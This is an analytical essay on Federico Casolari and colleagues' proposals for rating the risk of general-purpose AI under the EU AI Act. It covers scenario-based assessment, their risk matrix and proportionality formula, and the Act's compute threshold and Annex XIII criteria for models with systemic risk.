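# Federico Casolari on regulating general-purpose AI and foundation models in the EU AI Act

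## Casolari's writings and the AI Act's risk levels

Federico Casolari is professor of European Union law at the University of Bologna and head of its Department of Legal Studies. The research agenda on his university page, *Federico Casolari*, covers EU institutional and constitutional law, external relations, migration, and environmental and disaster law. It does not list artificial intelligence, but he belongs to the university's Centre for Digital Ethics. His work on AI deals mostly with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024.

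Casolari and a small group of co-authors have argued that, under the AI Act, regulators should rate the risk of general-purpose AI, such as the language model behind ChatGPT, by looking at concrete situations of use. They have also argued that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Both arguments bear on whether to attach duties to the model itself or to its uses, a choice that occupied the EU's legislators from 2021 to 2024.

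### The texts and who wrote them

Four texts set out the position. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues first made the argument in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper of May 2023. Claudio Novelli, the lead author, is a researcher in Casolari's department. The other co-authors are Antonino Rotolo, also of that department, and the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. The same five published a short version, *Taking AI risks seriously*, in July 2023. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues published a much longer version, *AI Risk Assessment*, in March 2024.

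The fourth text, *Generative AI in EU law* by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, has a partly different team and a wider subject, covering liability, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. It appeared as a working paper in January 2024 and as a journal article later that year. Philipp Hacker, a law scholar at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder, is a co-author. Casolari's own chapter on the Act, in Mezzetti (2024), *Science, Technology and Law*, concerns the Act's place in EU constitutional law and mentions general-purpose models only in a footnote on dates.

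Casolari co-wrote all four texts, but the July 2023 paper lists each author's contribution. Taddeo and Floridi wrote the opening section, which criticises the Act's risk categories. Novelli wrote the section that develops the assessment method, and Casolari and Rotolo wrote the section that applies it to a large language model, a form of general-purpose AI. All five worked on the conclusion and revised the whole paper.

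The authorship note in *Generative AI in EU law* lists Casolari under only one section, on liability and the AI Act, together with Novelli and Hacker. That section matters most here because it contains the criticism of the Act's rules for general-purpose models. There is less evidence of what Casolari contributed to the March 2024 paper, *AI Risk Assessment*. The journal prints "Not applicable" under author contributions, and the University of Bologna's repository entry lists Casolari, Rotolo and Floridi under preparation of the original draft without saying who drafted which section. Most of what follows is therefore the view of Casolari and his co-authors.

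The journal received *AI Risk Assessment* in September 2023 and accepted it in February 2024, four months before the Act's formal adoption. The paper's list of prohibited and high-risk uses follows a parliamentary draft of May 2023. Much of the criticism therefore addresses a text that was still changing, and some of the article numbers do not match the current law.

### The four levels

The AI Act is modelled on EU product safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. In a chapter of *An Introduction to Digital Data Law in the EU* (Schepisi, Capuano and Lattanzi, 2025), Federico Ferri, a colleague of Casolari's at Bologna, calls the Act a hybrid product safety instrument because it also has to protect fundamental rights. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Act imposes stricter duties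 for greater risks, which commentators usually sort into four levels.

| Level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Prohibition |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Conformity assessment, technical documentation, a risk management system |
| Limited | A chatbot | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
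| Minimal | A spam filter | No duties under the Act; voluntary codes of conduct |

The count of four risk levels goes back to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). The draft refers to only three categories, as Novelli and colleagues note in a footnote, and readers infer the fourth from the draft's lighter obligations.

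Most of the Act's provisions concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if it is used in a field listed in Annex III. These fields include education, employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The Annex III duties have not started yet. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, they were due on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus for AI has moved them to 2 December 2027. The separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

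### A law built on intended purpose

A system's risk level depends mainly on its intended purpose, the use for which its provider places it on the market. The provider develops the system, and the deployer uses it professionally. Novelli and colleagues quote a draft recital (an explanatory paragraph in a law's preamble) that classifies systems as high-risk if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights "in the light of their intended purpose". Both the severity and the probability of the harm count.

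The Act's risk levels work well enough for a product with a single purpose. Suppose a company writes software to rank job applicants. Employment is an Annex III field, so the software may fall into the high-risk level. The company knows that the risks fall on applicants and concern their rights, especially equal treatment, and it can test for unfair results before selling the software.

The procedure fails at the first step for a large language model, because there is no purpose to look up in Annex III until somebody adapts the model to a task. One customer may use it to draft marketing emails, another to summarise medical files and a third to rank applicants. Novelli and colleagues argue that if the purposes are unforeseeable, so are the fundamental values that the technology will affect, and the Act uses those values to set the level of risk.

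The Act's high-risk requirements include predicting a system's concrete impact on health, safety and fundamental rights. In the liability section of *Generative AI in EU law*, Casolari, Novelli and their colleagues doubt that developers can do this for a model with no specific purpose. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, similarly calls the Commission's proposal "a poor fit for foundation models" and points out that such models can show capabilities their developers never envisaged.

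A legislator who keeps to the four risk levels has two crude options. One is to call every general-purpose model high-risk because someone may use it for a high-risk purpose, which would give a model that mostly writes emails the same duties as a hiring tool. The other is to wait until someone builds a high-risk product on the model and make that builder responsible for everything, including training data the builder never chose and may be unable to inspect. Casolari and his co-authors worry mainly about the first option. They warn that treating all general-purpose AI alike might hurt innovation, and they propose rating it by scenarios of use instead.

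Nobody can assign a general-purpose model to one of the four risk levels in advance, because it has no specific purpose. But the law can still impose duties on the developer that don't depend on purpose. A developer can document how it trained a model, check the quality of the data and test for known weaknesses without knowing who the customers will be.

### Model, system, foundation model

Whether that last point helps depends on the distinction between a model and a system, which the early drafts did not draw. A model is the trained component, such as GPT-4, while a system is the product people use, such as ChatGPT or a hiring tool that uses GPT-4 to rank résumés. One model can be part of thousands of systems, each with its own purpose and level of risk.

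The final Act defines both general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems. Under the definition that SpringLex (2024) reproduces from the Official Journal, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality": it handles many different kinds of task well, and developers can build it into many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a company puts its own model into its own product and sells the product, the obligations for models apply in addition to those for systems, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This does not apply to models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

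The European Parliament chose the term "foundation model" in 2023. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes Parliament's definition, which covers a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The final Act no longer uses "foundation model" as a category, but in practice the term covers much the same models as "general-purpose AI model". Parliament's wording emphasizes how the developer trained and designed the model, while the final Act emphasizes what the model can do.

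Casolari and his co-authors do not distinguish strictly between AI systems and models. *AI Risk Assessment* describes general-purpose AIs as "systems" that people can deploy in many fields, but a sentence later it includes open-source models in the term. *Generative AI in EU law* calls them models throughout its discussion of the Act. The distinction matters because an objection to rating a system by its field of use does not automatically apply to a duty placed on a model.

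### The drafts up to June 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal based duties on how AI was used. Its stated aim was to address the "risks of specific uses of AI", and it had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A language model came under the high-risk rules only if it was part of a system with a high-risk purpose.

The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It added a new Title IA for AI systems with many possible purposes (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*). According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, would specify how the high-risk rules should apply to these systems after a detailed impact assessment,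 rather than the rules applying directly. The concern was that such technology could later become part of a high-risk system, as when image recognition software is used in live facial recognition.

Under this approach, the duty would fall on the provider of the general-purpose system before the system had any particular use, because it might later be put to a high-risk one. The content of the duty remained open. Bitkom (2022), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected to leaving so central a question to the EU's administration. Bitkom represents companies that would have borne the duties, but it was right that a provider could not have learned from the text exactly what it would have to do.

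Parliament went further in the position it adopted by a large majority on 14 June 2023, after its committees had agreed a text on 11 May. It kept the Commission's basic approach for AI in general, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) notes, but added Article 28b, which attached duties to the foundation model itself. Providers would have to comply before the model reached the market, whether they offered it on its own or inside a system or product, according to Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. They would have to show compliance through, among other things, the model's design and testing. Fieldfisher, a law firm, thought that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once had the May text been law. That forecast gives an idea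 of how heavy the new duties looked to people advising the industry.

Parliament also amended the rules on uses so that a system in an Annex III field would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk", judged by severity, intensity, likelihood, duration and the people it could affect. Deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the systems' impact on fundamental rights before putting them into use. In their working paper, Novelli and colleagues welcomed both changes as substantial progress, but criticised Parliament for supplying no method for either assessment and for confining both to high-risk systems.

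In *Generative AI in EU law*, Novelli and colleagues write that the drafters first classified general-purpose models as high-risk by default, then considered their downstream application, and finally gave them a separate classification. The institutions' formal positions do not support that sequence. *AI Risk Assessment* mentions an amendment that would have made general-purpose AI high-risk, but the Commission's proposal contained no such rule, the Council declined to apply the high-risk requirements directly, and Parliament wrote a separate article. The second stage resembles the Council's position of December 2022. The third had begun by June 2023, when Parliament gave foundation models their own duties.

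The difference affects how widely the criticism applies. A blanket high-risk label is easy to criticise for treating unlike cases alike. By the summer of 2023, however, the main alternative to rating uses was a separate set of duties on the model, alongside the four risk levels for systems. In a note written during the negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission on the final text, the Council of the European Union compared its own Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems with Parliament's Article 28b on foundation models. It explained that both were meant to share responsibility more fairly along the chain from developer to user. The political agreement of December 2023 kept duties on the model.

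## How to rate a general-purpose model by its uses

Casolari and his co-authors want to keep the AI Act's four risk levels but change how regulators assign them. Regulators would assess a risk scenario rather than the field of use. A scenario covers one concrete use of a system, its hazards, the people and values exposed, their vulnerability and the safeguards in place. The same hiring tool could then be high-risk at one company and limited-risk at another.

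In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli and colleagues argue that because general-purpose models have no fixed purpose, a regulator must either give them all the same risk level or let the level vary with the scenario. They conclude that scenarios "seem the only way" to regulate general-purpose AI in a graded manner. That goes too far, since a regulator could also grade models by properties that do not depend on use, such as their performance in capability tests. But scenarios may still be the best way to grade the danger of a particular use.

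### Scenarios for uses that nobody has foreseen

If nobody can foresee what people will do with a model, nobody can list those uses as scenarios either, so the argument against the Act's method also defeats the proposed replacement. Novelli and colleagues do not discuss this objection.

Scenarios suit a deployer with a definite use in mind much better than they suit a developer before release. On the day of release, a developer can't know that a particular school will use the model to mark essays. The school does know, and it can describe the pupils, what the marks decide and whether a teacher checks them.

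Two of Casolari's co-authors, Rotolo and Novelli, later worked on this problem without him. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) propose building scenarios in layers. Their example is a language model that generates legal texts. The assessor first names broad types of use, such as judicial decision-making and legislative drafting, then divides each into scenarios. For judicial decision-making, these include summarising, finding earlier cases and predicting judgments. For each scenario, the assessor lists the legal obligations and rights involved, notes which rights the use promotes or harms, and ranks the rights where they conflict. The conclusions are "defeasible", meaning the assessor withdraws them if new information, such as evidence of bias, undermines them.

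This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A regulator can work with an incomplete list that somebody keeps revising. However, a model for legal texts already has a purpose of sorts, and even a revisable list leaves out a harmful use until somebody thinks of it or it happens.

### Four determinants of risk

The co-authors took their method from climate research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, analyses risk in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Simpson and other climate researchers added response in 2021. Casolari and his co-authors see a similarity between the two fields: in both, the size of a risk depends on the context and on factors that influence each other. Applied to AI, the four determinants are:

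- **Hazard:** a source of possible harm, such as biased data, an opaque model or a coding mistake.
- **Exposure:** whatever the harm could reach, including people, property and the environment, but also rights such as privacy and equality.
- **Vulnerability:** whatever makes the harm more likely or worse for those exposed, such as poverty, age, poor education or the lack of a supervisory body.
- **Response:** existing measures that reduce the risk, including laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

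Including response means that the assessor rates the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company can lower its rating by adding human oversight.

Each determinant consists of individual drivers, which can interact in three ways. Aggregate drivers arise independently and add up, as when a system has both a coding mistake and careless supervision. Compounding drivers produce an effect in combination. For example, unrepresentative data does more damage in an overfitted model, one that has learned its training examples too closely to handle new cases well. Cascading drivers trigger one another, as when an opaque model becomes unpredictable and then hard to manage. Exposure can also cascade. A system that restricts access to education can damage equality and eventually democratic legitimacy. Novelli and colleagues argue that the Act misjudges risk because it does not account for these interactions.

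The assessor also considers risks from outside the system. In one example, a diagnostic system misses skin cancers because of bias, while outdated liability law leaves it unclear who must compensate the patients. Some of these risks come from regulation itself. Banning a system gives up its benefits and may discourage innovation, and whatever replaces it has its own dangers.

A legislator should consider these costs, but counting them as part of a system's risk is odd. Two equally dangerous systems could receive different risk levels because one matters more to European industry. The method also has a second stage that weighs the burden of regulation against the rights at stake, so the same costs could count twice.

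### The language-model example

In July 2023 Casolari and Rotolo applied the determinants to a language model specialised in dialogue, the kind ChatGPT had made popular. The hazards were the model's opacity, the size of its dataset and the poor quality or misuse of its training data. Together these can lead to discrimination. The exposed values included copyright and privacy. The assessor would balance these against values the model was meant to serve, such as public safety. Ethnicity, gender, wealth, age and education could make people more vulnerable to discrimination or misinformation.

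The responses included data-quality standards, transparency, bias checks, human oversight and differential privacy, which adds noise to training data so that attackers cannot extract personal information. The outside risks Casolari and Rotolo mentioned included unclear liability rules, which might contribute to a breakdown of the AI market, and strict rules on training data, which might weaken competition.

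This example does not contain a scenario of the kind the method requires. It specifies no particular user or use, and Casolari and Rotolo do not arrive at a risk level. They describe something closer to a profile of the model. Its developer controls most of the hazards and several of the responses, and could deal with them before the model has any customers. The example therefore gives some support to duties on the model, although it was meant to show how to rate AI by scenario.

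### The matrix

The determinants yield two estimates. Hazards and responses determine how likely the harm is, while hazards, exposed values and vulnerabilities determine how severe it would be. Novelli and colleagues then read the risk level from a matrix:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
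| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

The left-hand column is the most troubling part, because a major harm with a likelihood of 15 percent counts as limited risk, for which the Act requires little more than telling people they are dealing with AI. A serious harm with the same likelihood brings no duties. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe a similar weakness in any method that simply multiplies probability by severity. They argue that the Act puts severity first. It bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with some exceptions, because this severely interferes with rights, however probable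 the harm is.

The matrix also doesn't define the event whose likelihood the assessor should estimate. Gasiola and colleagues point out that harm may be improbable in a single interaction with an AI system but probable over a year of use. Suppose an interview tool has a one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm in each interview. Under the matrix, the risk is minimal for a single interview. Over 10,000 independent interviews, the chance of at least one such harm is about 63 percent, and the rating becomes "unacceptable". A popular language model is used in far more conversations than that, so its rating could depend on which event the assessor chooses.

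### Résumés and interviews

In *Generative AI in EU law*, Novelli and colleagues give an example that fits the method better. Employment is a high-risk field, but they say that using a language model only to optimise résumé screening can carry a very different risk from using it for automated interviews, where bias could be more common and human oversight less effective. They make this comparison while discussing which models should be exempt from the stricter rules of a proposed directive on AI liability, and they suggest fitting the Act's classes of general-purpose models to such real-world scenarios.

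They assign no values to the two uses. The values in the table below are illustrative, and so are the scenario details other than the difference in bias and oversight.

| | Résumé screening | Automated interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model leaves relevant experience out of a summary | The model scores some groups' answers lower |
| Exposure | Applicants' equal treatment | Applicants' equal treatment and privacy |
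| Vulnerability | Applicants with unusual careers | Applicants with a speech impairment or a strong accent |
| Response | A recruiter also reads the résumés | A recruiter sees only the final score |
| Severity | Moderate | Serious |
| Likelihood | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Level in the matrix | Limited | High |

The method rates two uses in the same field differently, for a reason a company can act on. If the recruiter stopped reading the résumés, harm would become more likely and the first tool might become high-risk.

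But small changes in judgment would alter this result. In a footnote to the matrix, Novelli and colleagues concede that someone else might rate a moderate harm with a likelihood of 0.20 to 0.40 as high-risk. The résumé tool falls in that cell, so this one change would put both tools at the same level. If the assessor put the likelihood of harm in interviews at 0.65 instead of 0.50, that use would be banned under the matrix. Few companies or authorities could estimate the likelihood of discrimination precisely enough to tell 0.50 from 0.65.

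Both tools may also run on the same model, and the two ratings do not determine how the regulator should rate that model. Rating it by its worst use would make nearly every capable model high-risk or worse, while rating it by its typical use would miss rare but dangerous uses. Ferrigno and colleagues add up the effects on rights across all types of use, counting protected rights as positive and harmed rights as negative, and giving more weight to higher-ranked rights, so benefits in one use can offset harm in another. They would minimise the risk by designing the model for the set of uses with the best total, but the developer of a general-purpose model has only partial control over what its customers do.

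### The proportionality test

The level from the matrix is provisional. In the second stage the assessor asks whether the burden of that level is proportionate, using a method from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Alexy's test has three parts. A measure must promote some value if it harms another (suitability), and no equally effective measure may do less harm (necessity). Finally, the greater the harm to one value, the more important it must be to satisfy the other (proportionality in the narrow sense). Novelli and colleagues express this last part in a simplified formula:

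W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

Here x is a value that the AI system serves, such as public safety, and y is a value that it endangers, such as privacy. I is the degree to which the duties or prohibitions of a risk level interfere with x. C is the importance of protecting y in the scenario, which the findings about hazards and vulnerabilities help determine. Wx and Wy are the abstract weights of the two values, regardless of the scenario.

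All four quantities use the scale 1, 2, 4, 16. For I, minimal risk scores 1, limited risk 2, high risk 4 and unacceptable risk 16. For C, the same numbers stand for light, moderate, severe and major importance. Novelli and colleagues accept a result between 1 and 4. A result above 4 means the risk level is too strict for the scenario, and a result below 1 means it is too lenient.

Their worked example is software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They assume its risk level is "unacceptable", as in the parliamentary draft of May 2023, so I is 16. The software serves safety, which has an abstract weight of 4. It endangers the principle of criminal culpability, which also has an abstract weight of 4 and a concrete importance of 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, which is just inside the accepted range, so they conclude the level is appropriate.

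They do not try the other levels. For high risk, I is 4 and the result is (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1, which is also inside the range. Limited risk gives 0.5 and minimal risk 0.25, so the test excludes both. The test is equally consistent with banning the software and with allowing it under the high-risk rules. For a court that wants to use the software, or a defendant whose sentence may depend on it, this choice matters most.

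The ambiguity arises because the range's upper end is four times its lower end, so two or even three levels on the scale can fit inside it. For example, if C is 1 and the abstract weights are equal, minimal, limited and high risk all pass. Alexy's necessity requirement could break a tie by favouring the milder level, but only if that level protects people as well as the stricter one does. The two sides would dispute whether the high-risk duties protect defendants as well as a ban would.

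The abstract weights alone can decide the outcome, even when nothing about the tool changes. In the automated interview example, suppose equality has an abstract weight of 4 and a concrete importance of 4. If efficient hiring also weighs 4, high-risk treatment scores 1 and passes. If efficient hiring weighs only 2, high-risk treatment scores 0.5 and fails, and only a ban, which scores 2, passes.

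Several slips make the paper's calculations harder to follow. Two of its sample calculations use the value 8, which is not on the scale. In the reoffending example, the paper calls the category that scores 16 "high-risk", although 16 stands for unacceptable risk. In the same example, it names safety as the value served but then describes the interference as one with legal certainty. It also gives 2 as a "light" value, when light is 1. These slips don't change the result of 4, but a regulator would have to correct them before using the paper to apply the test.

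Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can set binding values for fundamental rights, and say that an assessor could compare the quantities without numbers. They leave out one variable in Alexy's full formula, the reliability of the premises, to keep the exposition simple. This omission is serious for general-purpose models because the premises about their future use are so uncertain. Ferrigno and colleagues describe their later framework as qualitative, although they too use a numerical score to compare sets of uses.

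### Who would do the rating

Novelli and colleagues divide the work among several institutions. The Commission, probably through its AI Office, would set the main risk drivers, the outside risks that count and the abstract weights of the values. National authorities would build the scenarios and apply the proportionality test to particular cases. The EU Court of Justice would have the final say on whether the assessments respect the core of fundamental rights. In their working paper of May 2023, Novelli and colleagues wanted the EU legislator to set the drivers and weights. Under the later version, an executive body would decide how much equality weighs against safety. This is a considerable power because the weights can do much to determine the result.

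They consider this the least feasible of three applications. In the other two, deployers would use the method to contest a high-risk classification or to manage risk internally. The final Act includes a version of the option to contest a classification. Under Article 6(3), companies can take a system in an Annex III field out of the high-risk level if it poses no significant risk.

Casolari is more sceptical about this role for companies in his own chapter in Mezzetti, published in December 2024. He writes that it remains to be seen whether assigning them complex balancing decisions about fundamental rights will work, and he fears that it may further strengthen powerful private intermediaries. He notes that protecting those rights is usually the responsibility of public authorities. His doubts concern the Act's high-risk rules, but they apply equally to a deployer that uses the scenario method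 to lower its own rating.

Gasiola and colleagues call one way this could go wrong "risk hacking". A company could collect little data on harm, observe none and estimate the probability at zero. With the matrix, even lowering the estimated likelihood of a moderate harm from 0.45 to 0.35 would move the company's system from high to limited risk.

Giving the task to national authorities avoids this conflict of interest but may produce different ratings in different countries. Novelli and colleagues reply that accurate assessment has to depend on context, and that the Commission and the Court would supervise it. In his chapter, Casolari argues that the Act already lacks uniformity. He compares it to a platypus, an image an Advocate General of the Court of Justice had used for an EU regulation on foreign investment. The Act is formally a regulation, which should apply uniformly, but it depends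 so heavily on companies and national bodies that he calls it a "quasi-directive", after the type of EU law that leaves member states more discretion. National scenario ratings would make it even more like a directive. Casolari barely mentions general-purpose models in the chapter and leaves open how he would resolve this problem for them.

### Cost and complexity

Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that detailed scenarios have practical drawbacks compared with a list of fields. The list is crude, but companies can understand it and authorities can easily enforce it. Detailed scenarios would complicate the Act's procedures, might give companies too little guidance and could deter investment in the short term.

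They propose three remedies. The Commission could specify the key risk drivers for each field in Annex III, software could automate part of the assessment, and regulators could begin with a few deployers, perhaps those with lower-risk systems. They expect more accurate ratings to save money in the long term because fewer harmless systems would carry heavy duties.

This is plausible for a hiring tool. The Commission could publish a list of drivers for employment, and a company that showed its tool was low-risk would save the cost of the high-risk procedures. But Novelli and colleagues do not estimate the costs or savings, and the reply is weaker for general-purpose models. Each new use requires another assessment, so the versatility that made scenarios necessary also raises the cost. The most useful remedy, a list of drivers for each field, also helps only after somebody has chosen a field.

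## Deciding which models carry extra duties: the 2023 agreement and Casolari's criticism

A regulator that rates each use of an AI model separately has no rating for the model itself. In December 2023 the EU's legislators agreed to address this by sorting general-purpose models by capability, using training compute as a proxy. Casolari and his co-authors responded in a working paper posted weeks after the agreement and in a journal article published after the AI Act became law.

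### The agreement of December 2023

By autumn 2023, the trilogue negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission were moving towards graded duties for foundation models, with the heaviest for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy objected, arguing in a joint paper in November that the risk lies in how people apply AI, so the Act should regulate applications and not the technology itself. They opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, though these might follow if companies broke the code.

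Casolari and his co-authors also see risk as coming from specific uses, but they wanted public bodies to assign binding risk levels. The three governments would have relied on little more than developers' promises.

Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the negotiators reached a political agreement late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every general-purpose model would carry transparency duties, and models with systemic risk would carry additional duties. The three governments kept part of their idea, since a provider can use a code of practice to show that it complies. But the duties themselves are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaks them.

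### The rules as enacted

The rules are in Articles 51 to 55, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in their current form. They produce three sets of duties:

| Duty of the provider | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
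| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy on complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A model belongs in the last column if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other technical tests can establish this. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities once the provider has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its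 scientific panel.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

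Novelli and colleagues get the open-source exception backwards. They write in the journal article that providers of openly licensed models "need only meet technical documentation requirements", and cite Article 53(2). That paragraph exempts those providers from the documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary. The error also affects the article's liability proposal, part of which relies on that documentation.

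The open-source exception also applies only if the provider publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information and does not monetise the model. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidance, lists compulsory paid support and paid access through a hosting platform among the forms of monetisation.

### What the compute threshold does

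For a dense transformer, the standard design of a language model, BioDiritto gives this approximation from the guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of training operations, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameters should change.

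OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 operations, about one thirty-second of the threshold. Three versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, show what happens nearer the line:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Presumed systemic risk |
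|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Llama 3.1, small | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Llama 3.1, medium | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1, large | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

All four probably count as general-purpose models. For this category, the guidelines use a second, lower threshold of 10^23 operations in training, combined with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category however much compute its training used.

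The small Llama model is more capable than GPT-3 with less than a twentieth of the parameters, partly because Meta trained it on fifty times as much text. Compute reflects that extra training, so it predicts capability better than size does. But it is a poor guide to the risks of a particular use. A company that built a hiring tool on the medium Llama model would face much the same bias problems as one that used the large model, yet only the large model's provider would carry the extra duties.

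### The criticisms and Annex XIII

In the journal article, Novelli and colleagues make four objections to these rules. The classes do not account for how people use a model downstream. Compute does not reflect the context of use, the model's architecture or the quality of its training. Models below the threshold can be just as risky. And a count of operations does not show how several risks, or several interacting language models, can set off a chain of failures.

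Their discussion does not mention Annex XIII, which bears on every one of these points. It lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider when it designates a model:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set;
- the amount of training compute;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
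- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

Compute creates a presumption that the provider can rebut, and designation requires an overall assessment of the criteria, according to a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The complaint that the Act relies on compute alone is therefore wrong as a description of the law. The criteria include data quality, which the co-authors say the threshold misses, but they cover architecture only as far as the number of parameters reflects it.

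Their criticism about downstream use is stronger. The Annex's criteria include how many people and businesses use a model, but not what they use it for, how vulnerable the affected people are or what safeguards exist. A model that 10,000 businesses use to write advertising copy meets the same criterion as one that 10,000 businesses use to assess job applicants. In the Act's defence, its rules for high-risk systems cover the hiring tools separately. Classifying models by context as well would partly duplicate those rules, and no provider could know the context when it notifies the Commission, which may be before training has finished.

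The third objection depends on what "risky" means. Novelli and colleagues say that models trained with 10^23 or 10^24 operations "can be equally risky", and name GPT-3 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, but they offer no measurements. If they mean discrimination or false statements about people, they are probably right, and an older, weaker model may even be worse. But systemic risk in the Act means large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model does not pose systemic risk in this sense just because it makes more mistakes about job applicants.

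Their argument is stronger when they point to the trend towards smaller models that perform as well as larger ones. Their example is Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral. It uses only about 13 billion parameters for each token, so by the formula it would have needed nearly 130 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, many times what developers were using in 2023. If a developer built a dangerous model at that scale, it would fall below the threshold.

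The Commission could still designate such a model. According to BioDiritto, the guidelines also generally treat a smaller model that a provider distils from its own model (trains on the larger model's outputs) as part of the larger model's life cycle. That suggests a provider cannot avoid the extra duties simply by shrinking a model that already has them. A rival's efficient small model is harder to bring under these duties, because crossing the threshold triggers them automatically, while designation requires officials to notice the model, gather evidence and reach a decision. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

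The objection about chain reactions is the strongest of the four. All seven criteria describe a single model. Autonomy and access to tools come closest to addressing the objection, because they affect what a model could set in motion, but no criterion covers two models from different providers that act on each other's outputs. Article 55 requires the provider of a model in the systemic-risk class to assess risks that stem from its use, which could include such interactions. The providers of two less capable models outside this class have no such duty, even if the combination is dangerous.

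### From a single label to further criteria

The January 2024 working paper went further than the journal article. In it, Novelli and colleagues urged the legislators to drop the compute-based tiers. They proposed one separate label for models with broad capabilities and suggested that the term "GPAI" might be unnecessary.

A single label would have made the law simpler and avoided the need to defend the 10^25 threshold. But unless another test replaced the threshold, the law would not have distinguished a modest open model from the most capable one on the market. That is in tension with the co-authors' warning against treating all general-purpose AI alike. They could reply that the rules would vary by use instead. The duties attached to the label would still have to be either light enough for the modest model or heavy enough for the most capable one.

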